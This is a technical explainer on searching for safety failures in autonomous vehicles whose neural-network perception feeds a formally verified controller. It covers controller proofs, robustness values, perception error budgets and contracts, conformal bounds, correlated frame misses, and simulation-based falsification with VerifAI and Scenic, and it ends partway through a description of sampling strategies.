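# Searching for failures in systems where learned perception feeds verified control

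## How can a system fail when its controller has been proved safe?

Many self-driving cars, aircraft and robots steer and brake using two kinds of software. A neural network estimates what is around the vehicle from camera images or lidar readings (distances measured with laser pulses), and a conventional control program acts on that estimate. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that the control program keeps the vehicle safe, but the proof assumes that the estimate is accurate enough. If it isn't, the vehicle can crash even though the proof contains no mistake. Researchers search for the conditions that lead to such failures by running the whole system in simulation.

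### The loop from sensor to vehicle

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) breaks such a system into four components. The sensor produces a reading, such as an image, from the true state of the world (positions, speeds, headings). One state can produce many images, depending on light and weather. The perception network estimates the state from the image, often as only one or two numbers. The controller converts the estimate into a command, such as a steering angle or a braking force. The vehicle's dynamics, meaning the physics of how it responds, turn the command into a new state, which the sensor reads next.

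The sensor and the network together make up the learned perception, and the full cycle is the closed loop. Real software has more stages. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) describes Autoware, an open-source driving platform in which a planning stage between perception and control lays out a path of waypoints for the controller to follow.

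A car approaching a stationary obstacle is about the simplest example. It travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate, v²/2b, or 33.3 m. The controller's only rule is to brake fully once the obstacle is 38.3 m away. The car then stops 5 m short, provided the controller receives the exact distance, acts on it at once and gets the full 6 m/s² from the brakes.

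### What a controller proof covers

A proof about this rule shows that if the car starts far enough away, and its inputs and brakes meet the stated assumptions, every possible run is free of collisions. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used the theorem-proving program KeYmaera to prove theorems of this kind in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. They wrote the theorems in the form F → [α]G, where F describes the permitted starting states, α is a program that combines the controller's choices with the physics of motion, and [α]G means that the safety condition G holds after every run of α.

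For stationary obstacles, their robot may speed up only if its distance to the obstacle exceeds v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv). The first term is the stopping distance. The second allows for the robot accelerating at its maximum rate A for up to time ε before the controller acts again. With ε = 0.1 s and A = 2 m/s², the braking car would need 36.0 m at 20 m/s, compared with a stopping distance of 33.3 m.

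A later theorem in the same paper allows for inaccurate positioning. Its model lets the measured position take any value, then excludes every run in which that value lies more than a distance Δp from the true position. The controller keeps an extra Δp of clearance. The theorem covers only the remaining runs, so a collision in a run with a larger error doesn't contradict it. The theorem also proves only passive safety, which means the robot never hits anything while it is moving. If a moving obstacle runs into a robot that has already stopped, the robot has still met its specification.

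*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) divides an emergency-braking system into a chain of contracts, which makes it easy to see which parts are unproved. The perception system must output a distance within a given error bound, the controller must brake fully when that distance falls below a danger threshold, and full braking must slow the car by a given amount. The paper proves the controller's contract in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, but the proof applies to the distance the controller receives, even if it differs from the true distance. The paper assumes that the brakes provide the required slowdown with a probability of at least 99%. For perception, it relies on sensor makers' guarantees in favourable conditions and on simulated tests in other conditions.

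Ishii measured how often a proof's assumptions hold in working software. The proof shows that a simplified model of Autoware's path-following controller keeps the vehicle close to its planned path, but it does not cover collisions. Ishii ran 163 driving tasks in two simulators and cut the logs into stretches, each ending at a target waypoint. With tolerances of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, 83.9% of the stretches in the simpler simulator and 77.3% in the more detailed one met every assumption and reached the target. No stretch that met every assumption missed its target, which is consistent with the theorem. The other 16% to 23% failed at least one assumption, so the theorem did not apply to them, even if the drive went well.

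The research literature uses the word "verified" loosely. The controllers of Mitsch, Vin and Ishii come with machine-checked proofs, though Ishii's proof is about a model of the software. Many other studies use a simple controller with no proof of its own. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021), a network estimates a taxiing aircraft's sideways offset p from the runway's centreline and its heading error θ, and a proportional rule sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The paper verifies the loop as a whole, with a small image-generating network in place of the camera. Some benchmarks have no conventional controller. One of the two in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) is an emergency-braking system whose network goes directly from image to braking force.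 A failure in either kind of system is still informative about perception, but it does not show bad inputs causing a system with a proved controller to fail.

### Perception error and system failure

A perception error is any difference between the perceived state and the true one. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers two classes: misdetection, in which the network misses an object or reports one wrongly, and measurement noise, in which the measured values are inaccurate. A system failure, which is a run of the closed loop that violates its safety specification, can occur without a perception error, and vice versa.

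*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) describes a simulated emergency-braking system in which some classifier errors lead to collisions and others are harmless. Beyond the radar's 30 m range, the system relies on a camera and an image classifier to detect the car ahead. When the vehicle started at 25 mph, 45 m from a stationary car, the classifier missed the car but no collision followed. A miss at the same speed from 40 m led to a collision. A miss at 24 mph from 35 m was harmless, so distance alone does not determine whether a miss causes a collision.

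In the same paper's calculations, a car that starts 4.88 m from the stationary car crashes at every speed considered from 4 to 40 mph, even when the radar is exact and the classifier is always right. Likewise, if the obstacle first appears 30 m ahead of the braking car, the car hits it at about 6.3 m/s, however good the network is. If a wet road cuts the braking rate to 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop, so a rule that brakes at 38.3 m is too late.

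Engineers can separate the two causes by replacing the network's estimates with the true values and rerunning the failures. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, did this for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system with a neural network and a handwritten steering controller. When they supplied the true position and heading, every failure they had found disappeared, so they attributed all of them to the network. A system can also fail for both reasons. In a simulated drive around a broken-down car, Seshia (2021), in *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, traced one failure to a network that put an obstacle at 14.5 m when it was 30 m away, and another to a speed outside the controller's own assumptions. Retraining the network addresses the first failure, but the second calls for a redesigned controller.

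### Specifications and the robustness value

To call a run a failure, an engineer needs an exact statement of what every run must satisfy. Researchers usually write this specification in a temporal logic, a notation for claims about how quantities change over time, in which G means "always" and F means "eventually". For the braking car, G(d > 0) requires the distance d to the obstacle to stay above zero throughout the run. Fremont and colleagues required the plane steered using TaxiNet to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline at all times. If a run began further out, the plane had to come within 1.5 m in the first ten seconds and then stay there.

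These formulas are about true quantities such as distance and offset. However, *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that a perception network works in an internal representation with no ready-made variable for distance. A simulator avoids this problem because it holds the true state, so a monitor can read the distance directly.

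A formula is either true or false for a given run. The robustness value is a number that is positive when the run satisfies the specification and negative when the run violates it, and its magnitude grows with the run's distance from the boundary between the two. To compute it, a condition such as d > 0 is given the score d at each moment. "Always" takes the lowest score over the run, "eventually" takes the highest, "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "not" reverses the sign.

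With exact perception, the braking car's run looks like this from the moment it brakes:

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance to obstacle (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 38.3 |
| 1 | 14 | 21.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 5.3 |
| 3.33 | 0 | 5.0 |

The lowest distance is 5.0 m, so the robustness value is 5.0. A stricter specification that required a gap of more than 2 m would give the same run a value of 3.0. Suppose the network overestimates the distance by 7 m. The controller receives 38.3 m when the obstacle is 31.3 m away, and the car is 2 m short of the distance it needs to stop. The robustness value is −2.0 if the simulator lets the car continue through the obstacle. A simulator that halts at the moment of contact would return zero, however bad the failure was.

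### Falsification and proof

Falsification is the search for a run that violates the specification. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the usual form of the problem, which is to take a simulation model and a temporal-logic formula and find a starting condition and a sequence of inputs whose run violates the formula. Such a run, together with the conditions that produced it, is a counterexample. The robustness value makes the search practical because a program can look for conditions that lower it, and a run that scores 0.4 is a more promising starting point for further search than one that scores 5. The same paper warns that the value tends to change abruptly and have many local minima, so most tools use search methods that don't need derivatives.

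A proof shows that every run of the model satisfies the specification, while falsification searches for a run that violates it. A single counterexample rules out such a proof, but a search that finds none does not prove that none exists. Even if the braking car stops short in a thousand simulated approaches, a low sun on the next one could hide the obstacle until it is too late. Vin and colleagues add that falsification does not yield a probability of failure either, because it is meant to find violations, not to estimate how common they are.

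Mitsch and colleagues note that a formal proof can show that a model has no bugs but not that the model is realistic. Likewise, a counterexample shows that the simulated system can fail, but the real vehicle may behave differently.

### Why a labelled image set is not enough

Testing the network alone, by counting its mistakes on images with known answers, would take much less effort than testing the whole vehicle. One obstacle is that nobody can say exactly what the network should do. In *VERIFAI*, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) consider a formal specification for a perception component extremely difficult, if not impossible, to write, so they judge the network by what the whole vehicle does.

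An overall score also doesn't show where the mistakes occur. Watson and colleagues report that TaxiNet's network estimates heading correctly on 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones, so the overall score depends mostly on the mix of bright and dark images in the set. The timing of mistakes also matters, though it doesn't change the score. Suppose the braking car's camera delivers 20 images a second and the network misses the obstacle in six of them. If all six misses come before the car is within 38.3 m of the obstacle, they have no effect, because the controller would not have braked yet. If they come in a row from 38.3 m onwards, the car travels another 6 m before it brakes, and it hits the obstacle.

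Closed-loop experiments confirm that the two kinds of test disagree. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested three steering networks on sequences of labelled images and in a driving simulator, with more than 700 scenarios in all. Large errors on the images always went with severe safety violations in the simulator, but many violations also came from networks whose errors on the images were small. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier paper from the same project, explains that small steering errors add up over time until the car leaves its lane. Tests on a fixed set of images miss this because an error on one image doesn't change the car's position in the next.

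Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which testing a network on individual images could replace testing it as it drives. They found none in which the two agreed with a probability above 71%. The networks they tested steered the car directly, with no separate controller. A controller can keep a vehicle safe despite some perception errors, as the harmless misses in the emergency-braking study show, so in systems that have one, even a large error on an image may be a poor predictor of a crash.

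## How much perception error may the controller be given?

The braking car starts to brake 38.3 m from the obstacle, 5 m earlier than it must, and perception errors reduce this margin. If the network overestimates the distance by e metres, the car brakes e metres late. If the network also misses the obstacle for k frames in a row just when the car should brake, the car travels another k metres, since it moves 1 m per frame at 20 m/s and 20 frames a second. The car stops in time only if e + k is below 5. With an overestimate of 2 m, it still stops in time after two missed frames but not after three.

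The car's error budget is the amount of perception error the controller can tolerate while the system stays safe. Underestimates of the distance to an obstacle don't count against it because they make the car brake early, though early braking can be dangerous if another car is close behind.

The 5 m budget follows from the safety requirement, but only for one speed and one road surface. If the car brakes at 5.5 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², it needs 36.4 m to stop and the budget shrinks to 2 m. At 15 m/s on a dry road, the car stops in 18.8 m, so the same rule leaves a budget of 19.6 m and each missed frame uses up 0.75 m. An engineer can set one bound for the worst case, let the bound vary with the conditions, or permit errors up to a maximum rate. In each case, it matters whether the engineer derived the figure from the safety requirement, measured it on data or assumed it.

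### A fixed bound inside the control law

Mitsch and colleagues added a fixed bound on perception error to the clearance in their robot's rule. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) does the same for a much wider class of controllers.

A control barrier function h gives each state a number that is zero or positive when the state is safe. For the braking car, h can be d − v²/2b, the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully now. With exact perception, the controller keeps the system safe by always choosing a command u that satisfies

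L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x)).

The first term is the rate at which h changes without any command, and the second is the rate of change that the command adds. On the right, α is an increasing function that equals zero at zero, so h can fall quickly while the margin is large but can't fall at all once the margin is gone.

The controller has only an estimate x̂ of the state, which may be wrong by up to ε. The measurement-robust condition therefore subtracts a safety margin:

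L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)·u − ε(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

Here ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ limit how fast L_f h, α(h) and L_g h can change as the state changes, so the error can distort these three quantities by at most εℓ₁, εℓ₂ and εℓ₃. The term with ℓ₃ also grows with the size of the command, ‖u‖, because a mistake about the effect of the brakes matters more the harder the car brakes.

If only the distance is wrong in the braking-car example, ℓ₁ and ℓ₃ are zero, because neither the car's closing speed nor the effect of its brakes depends on the distance. If α is also linear, the condition becomes the original one with d̂ − ε in place of d̂. The controller then treats the obstacle as ε metres closer than it appears, which is the clearance rule again. An error in speed would involve all three terms.

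Dean and colleagues also turn the condition round to find the largest error that it can tolerate in a given state x:

ε(x) < max{ ‖L_g h(x)‖ / 2ℓ₃ , (L_f h(x) + α(h(x))) / 2(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) }.

The first expression is large where commands have a strong effect on h, and the second is large where the system would stay safe without help. This bound comes from the safety requirement, but it doesn't limit the size of the command. If the braking car's only error is in distance, the bound allows an error of any size, because unlimited brakes could always compensate. Real brakes are limited, so the bound can be far too loose for a real vehicle.

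The paper's simulated test used a Segway, a two-wheeled robot that has to balance. A model trained on 800 camera images estimated the robot's position and tilt, and the controller assumed an error of at most 0.2. An ordinary barrier function let the robot leave its safe set, while the measurement-robust one kept it inside. The largest error in the safe run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed limit. Dean and colleagues chose the 0.2 and estimated the constants ℓ by sampling, so they applied an exact theorem to inexact numbers. They also note that machine learning research tends to study average error, whereas their theorem needs a bound on the error at every point.

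Yun and Azizan (2025) point out in *ATOM-CBF* that a network's error on unfamiliar images can far exceed a fixed bound, and that earlier tests of such bounds used simple models or constant offsets instead of deep networks. Their controller widens its margin when the network's uncertainty score is higher. This score can be, for example, the disagreement among several separately trained networks. On calibration data, they compute the ratio of the actual error to the score. They discard outliers, take the largest remaining ratio and multiply it by the score of each new image. This kept a small racing car and a four-legged robot safe in simulation. But the method depends on uncertainty rising with error, so an image with a large error and a low score would get a small margin. Yun and Azizan accordingly describe their safety assurances as empirical.

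### Measuring the bound with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns measured errors into a bound that holds with a stated probability. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, apply it to whole runs. They record the largest error in each of M calibration runs and sort these values from smallest to largest. The bound is the value at position (M + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted chance that the bound fails. In a new run, the error stays within the bound at every sampled moment with probability at least 1 − α.

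With 99 calibration runs and α = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest value. With α = 1%, it is the largest value, and fewer runs would give no finite bound. A finite bound with a one-in-a-million chance of failure would require at least 999,999 runs.

The method needs no model of how errors arise, but the runs must be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. The new run is then equally likely to take any rank among the M + 1. Successive frames of one run are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) describes a common workaround, which is to compute a separate bound for each time step and divide α among the steps. If α is 5%, a five-second approach at 20 frames a second leaves 0.05%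 for each frame. That requires at least 1,999 calibration runs, and the bounds become too loose to be useful as runs get longer. Jahanshahi and Chen avoid the problem by treating each run as a single sample, so errors within it may depend on one another in any way.

Exchangeability between runs is still a strong condition. The new run must come from the same closed-loop process as the calibration runs, with the same controller and the same mix of roads and weather. Changing the controller changes the vehicle's path, and therefore the images the network receives. Adding the bound to the controller is such a change, so runs recorded beforehand may no longer be representative.

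The probability is also an average over runs. If one run in twenty takes place in fog, a 95% bound can fail in every foggy run and still be valid. Geng and colleagues address part of this by dividing the states into regions and computing a bound for each, with the total chance of failure shared among them. If images blur at high speed, the bound can be large there and smaller elsewhere. In two case studies, one with a camera and one with a tenth-scale racing car that used lidar, this gave a much tighter prediction of where the vehicle could go than bounds that varied only with time. But the regions can separate fog from sunshine only if the state includes the weather.

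### Perception contracts

An error budget that varies can allow much more error than a fixed one. When the braking car is 100 m from the obstacle, overestimating the distance by 30 m has no effect, and neither does missing the obstacle completely. The controller only has to receive an estimate of 38.3 m or less before the true distance falls to 33.3 m.

A perception contract states the permitted perception error as a testable condition. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines the contract as a map M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. The map must satisfy conformance and correctness. Conformance means that the real perception system's estimates lie in M(x) for every state and environment covered. Correctness means that the closed loop stays safe whichever estimates in M(x) perception returns. Larger sets M(x) make conformance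 easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove.

Li and colleagues learn the sets from data. They fit one function to the typical estimate in each state and another to the radius around that estimate that contains a chosen share of the estimates. To be 99.9% confident that true conformance is at most one percentage point below the measured figure, they need about 34,500 samples (ln(1000)/(2 × 0.01²)).

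The first contract learned this way may be too loose for the proof. Their algorithm, DaRePC, tightens it in a loop, starting from a range of environments and one "nominal" environment in which the system can operate safely:

1. Learn a contract from samples across the current range of environments.
2. Compute all the states that the vehicle could reach if perception returned any permitted estimate.
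3. If all these states satisfy the safety requirement, accept the contract. If at some moment none of them do, report the starting states and environments as a counterexample.
4. If only some of them do, split the set of starting states, drop environments in which the estimates are far from the truth, and return to step 1.

The algorithm therefore shrinks the set of conditions until the controller can cope with the errors that remain. One test simulated an aircraft approaching a runway from 2.3 km away. A neural network found key points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turned them into a position and heading. The environment had two parameters, ambient light and the angle of the sun.

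After 12 refinements, DaRePC found a set of lighting conditions and a contract that passed the safety check, with 92.4% conformance against a target of 90%. All 30 simulated landings within those conditions met the requirement, and 8 of 10 outside them violated it. Unexpectedly, some of the excluded conditions had nearly normal ambient light, where glare from the sun at certain angles hid the runway's key points, whereas in dimmer light sun at those angles helped. For a second set of starting positions, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulations of it violated the requirement.

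The other test flew a drone through a series of gates in fog and changing light. Its perception was so sensitive that Li and colleagues lowered the conformance target to 70%. The algorithm reached 72.4% conformance after 23 refinements. All 20 simulated flights inside the accepted conditions were safe, and 19 of the 20 outside them were unsafe.

In both tests, the contract separated good conditions from bad ones well, but it did not prove the real perception system safe. The proof holds only if every estimate lies within the contract. In the 30 successful landings, about 410 of 30,000 estimates fell outside it, or roughly 14 per landing, so the theorem did not apply to a typical landing. Those landings were safe because the stray estimates happened to do no harm. Conformance is also an average, so it does not show whether the stray estimates are scattered or clustered at the worst moment.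 Li and colleagues add that the measured conformance holds only while the conditions of use match those under which the samples were collected.

An engineer can also adapt the controller to the errors. In a simulated example from *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (Ghosh, Ravanbakhsh and Seshia), a car must brake for traffic cones around a broken-down vehicle, using unreliable estimates of its distance to the cones. The method infers a simple model of the errors from simulated runs, chooses control settings that are safe under that model, and searches for counterexamples, which it uses to improve both. The first settings failed easily. The second failed only in a few cases, all with a broken-down car similar in colour to the cones. The search found no counterexample to the third. This method develops the error budget and the controller together, but the accuracy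 of the error model is limited by how well the search finds counterexamples.

### Using a contract while the vehicle moves

A perception contract starts from the true state, which isn't available on a moving vehicle, so an inverse contract starts from the estimate instead and returns a set of states that should contain the true one.

Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, used an inverse perception contract to land a real quadcopter on a small pad. They trained a neural network on 5,000 measurements to draw an ellipsoid around the pad's likely position. If the ellipsoid did not fit in a 10 × 10 × 5 cm box, the quadcopter moved and measured again. It landed safely in all 10 trials. When it relied on its first position estimate instead, without the ellipsoid, it failed in 9 of 10. The perception system was a conventional marker detector,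 and most of its error came from poor synchronisation between the camera and the motion-tracking system.

That contract, too, was valid only under the conditions in which Sun and colleagues collected their data. In the original configuration, the true position fell outside the ellipsoid in 0.19% of measurements. When they increased the lag of the camera images by changing a buffer setting from 1 to 5, with the same camera, pad and detector, the figure rose to 11.05%.

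*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies the idea to a car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. For each estimate, the method generates a set of possible true states and passes the riskiest one to the controller. For example, if the obstacle could be 33 to 40 m away, the controller acts as if it were at 33 m. The corrected loop is provably safe as long as the set always contains the true state.

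Miao and colleagues tested 54 simulated scenarios, covering every combination of three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception. With the real networks, only the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe, and the other 45, in rain and fog, ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the drives by 2.8% on average. Miao and colleagues traced the remaining 12 failures to moments when the set did not contain the true state. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

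Their results also depended on the controller. Although the networks, tracks and weather were the same, the correction rescued all 15 bad-weather scenarios with one steering controller, 12 with another and only 6 with the third, so an error budget worked out for one controller can't be assumed to hold for another.

### Permitting errors at a certain rate

No perception system is always right, so some engineers state the allowed error as a rate. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues start from the record of human drivers in *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022). In 2019, German motorways had 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion km, or about one every 130,000 hours at an average of 100 km/h. They suggest that automated vehicles should be 10 to 100 times better than humans, with a mean time between failures of one million or ten million hours.

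Their model relates this target to perception by the equation λ = λ_p × p_S, where λ is the rate of vehicle failures, λ_p is the rate of serious perception errors, and p_S is the probability of being in a situation where such an error causes a collision. The mean time between failures is 1/λ. From 150 hours of motorway traffic filmed by drones, Oboril and colleagues calculated that a car spends about 20% of its time in situations where missing the vehicle ahead would be dangerous. A target of one million hours between failures therefore allows about five serious misses per million hours.

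The model can also estimate a collision rate from measured perception errors. Oboril and colleagues ran a lidar-based detector on 1.4 hours of recorded driving and found three serious misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. Counting each frame as a miss gives 12.1 misses per hour, which the model converts to a collision about every 0.4 hours. The academic detector found around 90% of objects, and Oboril and colleagues expect a commercial vehicle with several kinds of sensor to do much better.

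The traffic data are measured, and the target comes from accident statistics and a judgement about how much safer machines should be. The multiplication assumes that perception errors and dangerous situations occur independently. Dense traffic may well make both more likely, since cars hide one another and drive closer together. The formula would still hold if λ_p were the error rate in dangerous situations, but the average rate over all driving could be much too low.

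The collision rate also depends on how misses are counted. If the three misses count as three events instead of 17, the same data give a collision about every 2.3 hours. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats each frame as a new situation, so one 500-frame miss and 100 five-frame misses produce the same rate. For the braking car, a five-frame miss at the critical moment just uses up the budget, while a 500-frame miss lasts 25 seconds.

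### Do frames fail independently?

Treating frames as independent can make a system look extremely safe. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives the example of a detector that is right 99% of the time and a car that crashes if the detector misses an obstacle for a full second. At 20 frames a second, the probability of missing the obstacle in 20 given consecutive frames is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper uses this figure to show why ordinary simulation would never find such a crash.

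But if fog, glare or an unusual paint colour hides an obstacle in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. If the detector still misses 1% of frames overall, but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability of missing all 20 frames in a given consecutive run is 0.01 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.0014.

| Given frames in a row | All missed, if misses are independent | All missed, if 90% of misses continue |
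|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0066 |
| 20 | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.0014 |

The relevant row for the braking car is five frames, because the car hits the obstacle after five misses even if its distance estimates are exact. A detector with independent misses would cause a collision once in ten billion approaches, and one with persistent misses about once in 150. Both detectors score 99% on a test that counts missed frames.

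The 90% is only an illustration, but real misses seem to persist. The three in the lidar recordings lasted 17 frames in total at five frames a second, an average of just over a second each. At 20 m/s the braking car would travel more than 20 m in that time, over four times its budget. Three misses are too few to estimate a rate, but they are hard to reconcile with errors being independent from frame to frame. The scenarios of Miao and colleagues also suggest that errors persist, since every failure came in bad weather and bad weather lasts for the whole drive.

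Innes and Ramamoorthy's method uses a learned error model in which the chance of a miss depends on the obstacle's type, position and visibility, so it captures some of this persistence. They acknowledge that it leaves out weather and time of day. The error budget for a system like the braking car therefore needs to limit how long a miss can last, as well as the miss rate.

### What standards and detection scores leave open

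ISO 21448 is the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a camera dazzled by the sun. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) examined its 2019 forerunner, ISO/PAS 21448. ISO/PAS 21448 requires manufacturers to identify events that could trigger hazardous behaviour, including bad weather and poor reflections, and to assess their effect on safety. It lists aspects of perception to test but leaves the tests to the manufacturer. It was written for driver-assistance systems that a human supervises, and states that it is probably not sufficient for higher levels of automation.

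UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, is slightly more specific. It calls for rates of missed objects and false alarms as evidence that perception performs acceptably. Neither rate reflects whether an error could lead to a collision.

The scores that developers use to compare detectors have the same weakness, and they may not count errors in a way that matches the budget. Hoss and colleagues describe benchmarks that accept a detection if it lies within a set distance of the true object, for example 2 m. With that limit, a detection that overestimates the distance to the object by 1.9 m counts as correct, although it uses more than a third of the braking car's budget. A detection that underestimates the distance by 2.1 m counts as both a missed object and a false alarm, although it only makes the car brake early.

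One alternative is to score an error by its effect on the vehicle's plans. The planning KL-divergence, or PKL, compares the motion a planner chooses when given the detector's output with the motion it chooses when given the objects' true positions. Hoss and colleagues report that using PKL as the main score would have significantly changed the rankings in a public detection contest based on the nuScenes driving dataset. PKL also agreed better with people's judgements of which errors were dangerous. However, a large change in the plan can be harmless if the vehicle has room to spare.

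## How does a search through simulated scenarios find a failure?

Engineers simulate many drives under different conditions to find which weather, time of day or type of obstacle would make the network exceed the braking car's error budget. They use the results to decide which conditions to try next.

### The loop in VerifAI

VerifAI, the open-source toolkit of Dreossi and colleagues, runs this kind of search. The engineer supplies a model of the system that a simulator can run (the perception network, the controller and the vehicle's dynamics), a description of the environment and a specification. VerifAI then repeats these steps:

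1. A sampler picks a value for each parameter of the scenario, such as 4:40 pm, a clear sky and a grey car 80 m ahead.
2. VerifAI sends the values to the simulator, which builds the scene.
3. The simulator runs the closed loop, rendering a new camera image for the network each time the car moves.
4. A monitor reads the true distances from the recorded run and computes the robustness value.
5. VerifAI records the parameters and the result. Counterexamples go into an error table with a row for each one and a column for each parameter.
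6. The sampler picks the next test, with or without regard to the earlier results.

VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box that takes in a configuration and returns a trajectory. It therefore works with many simulators, but it can't tell how a small change in a parameter would change the result without running another simulation. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) report in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* that a simulation can take a minute or more, so a thousand tests could take 17 hours. By running five simulators at once, they completed 2.7 to 5 times as many tests in the same period.

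In one of VerifAI's first case studies, a simulated car had to change lanes around a broken-down car and traffic cones. A network estimated the distance to the cones, and the lane change began when the estimate fell below 15 m. The search could vary the position and orientation of every object, the colour of the broken-down car, and the moving car's cruising speed and reaction time. In one crash it found, the broken-down car was orange and the network detected it instead of the cones. The moving car started its lane change too early, completed only part of it and crashed.

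Engineers can use the error table to find what such crashes have in common. For parameters with a natural order, such as position, VerifAI uses principal component analysis to find the combinations of parameters along which the counterexamples vary most. For unordered parameters, such as car model, it looks for the values that recur most often.

### Why the search varies scenes and not pixels

A search can vary a handful of parameters that describe an approach, such as the time, the cloud cover and the obstacle's position, and every combination gives a recognisable scene. It could in principle change the camera images directly instead, but nearly all combinations of brightness values look like static. Even a small greyscale image of 100 × 50 pixels has 5,000 of these values, and a five-second approach at 20 images a second has 500,000.

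The images also depend on what the car does. If it brakes slightly earlier, the next image must show the obstacle slightly further away, so nobody can choose the whole sequence of images in advance. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to methods that treat the sensor signal as an input that can be chosen freely. It proposes searching over environments instead and letting the simulator generate the signal.

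Searching over scene parameters also finds failures that an engineer can act on. If orange cars confuse the network, the engineer can add pictures of orange cars to its training data. But the search finds only failures that its parameters can express. If the broken-down car had always been grey, the search would have missed the crash caused by its colour.

*PerturbationDrive* (2026) searches over ready-made distortions of the camera image. The types of distortion normally have no order, so an evolutionary search has no measure of how close one type is to another. The framework therefore ranks the distortions by the strength of their effect and searches over the rank.

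### A scenario written in Scenic

VerifAI's users can describe the environment in Scenic, a probabilistic programming language. A Scenic program defines a distribution over scenes, and each draw from it gives one concrete scene. The program below, for the braking car, adapts lines from the runway and badly parked car examples in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, a tutorial by Seshia, Torfah and colleagues (2021).

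```
param time = Range(6, 18)
param cloud = Uniform(0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5)
ego = Car on lane.median
obstacle = Car offset by Range(-1, 1) @ Range(50, 100),
    facing Range(-90, 90) deg relative to roadDirection
require 15 deg <= abs(relative heading of obstacle) <= 45 deg
```

The first line draws a time between 6 am and 6 pm, with every moment equally likely, and the second picks one of six cloud types. The third puts the car under test, which Scenic calls `ego`, at a random point on the centerline of a lane taken from the map.

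The fourth line puts a second car 50 to 100 m ahead and up to 1 m to either side. The `@` sign joins the sideways and forward distances into one position. The fifth line turns this car up to 90 degrees either way from the direction of the road. The last line rejects any scene in which the turn is less than 15 or more than 45 degrees. Only 60 of the 180 possible degrees remain, so two draws in three would be rejected. Scenic can rule out some impossible regions before drawing, which avoids some redraws.

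This program can't produce a failure at night, in rain or with a pedestrian, however long the search runs, and the constraint excludes a car parked in line with the road. The distributions also affect how soon the search finds a failure. If the network fails only under one cloud type between 5 pm and 5:30 pm, random draws produce those conditions on average once in 144 tests (6 cloud types × 24 half-hours). That frequency comes from the program and may be very different on a real road.

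Scenic can also describe behaviour over time, such as a parked car that pulls out as the tested car approaches. In the tutorial, one program makes a lead car stop and start repeatedly, and the same program runs in two simulators. Scenic samples from its own distributions without using earlier results, but the language lets an outside sampler control chosen parameters.

### How samplers choose the next test

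**Uniform random sampling** assumes nothing about where the failures are. The number of tests needed to find one depends only on how common failures are. If 1% of scenes fail, the first failure takes 100 tests on average, and if 0.01% fail, it takes 10,000.

**A Halton sequence** spreads its tests more evenly. It repeatedly halves the range of the first parameter, which gives ½, ¼, ¾, ⅛ and so on. In the program above, the first four tests would be at noon, 9 am, 3 pm and 7:30 am. To keep the parameters from rising and falling together, the second uses thirds, the third uses fifths, and so on. Even spacing helps if the failing region is wide enough for one of the points to land in it. With many parameters, the gaps between points are large even after thousands of tests.

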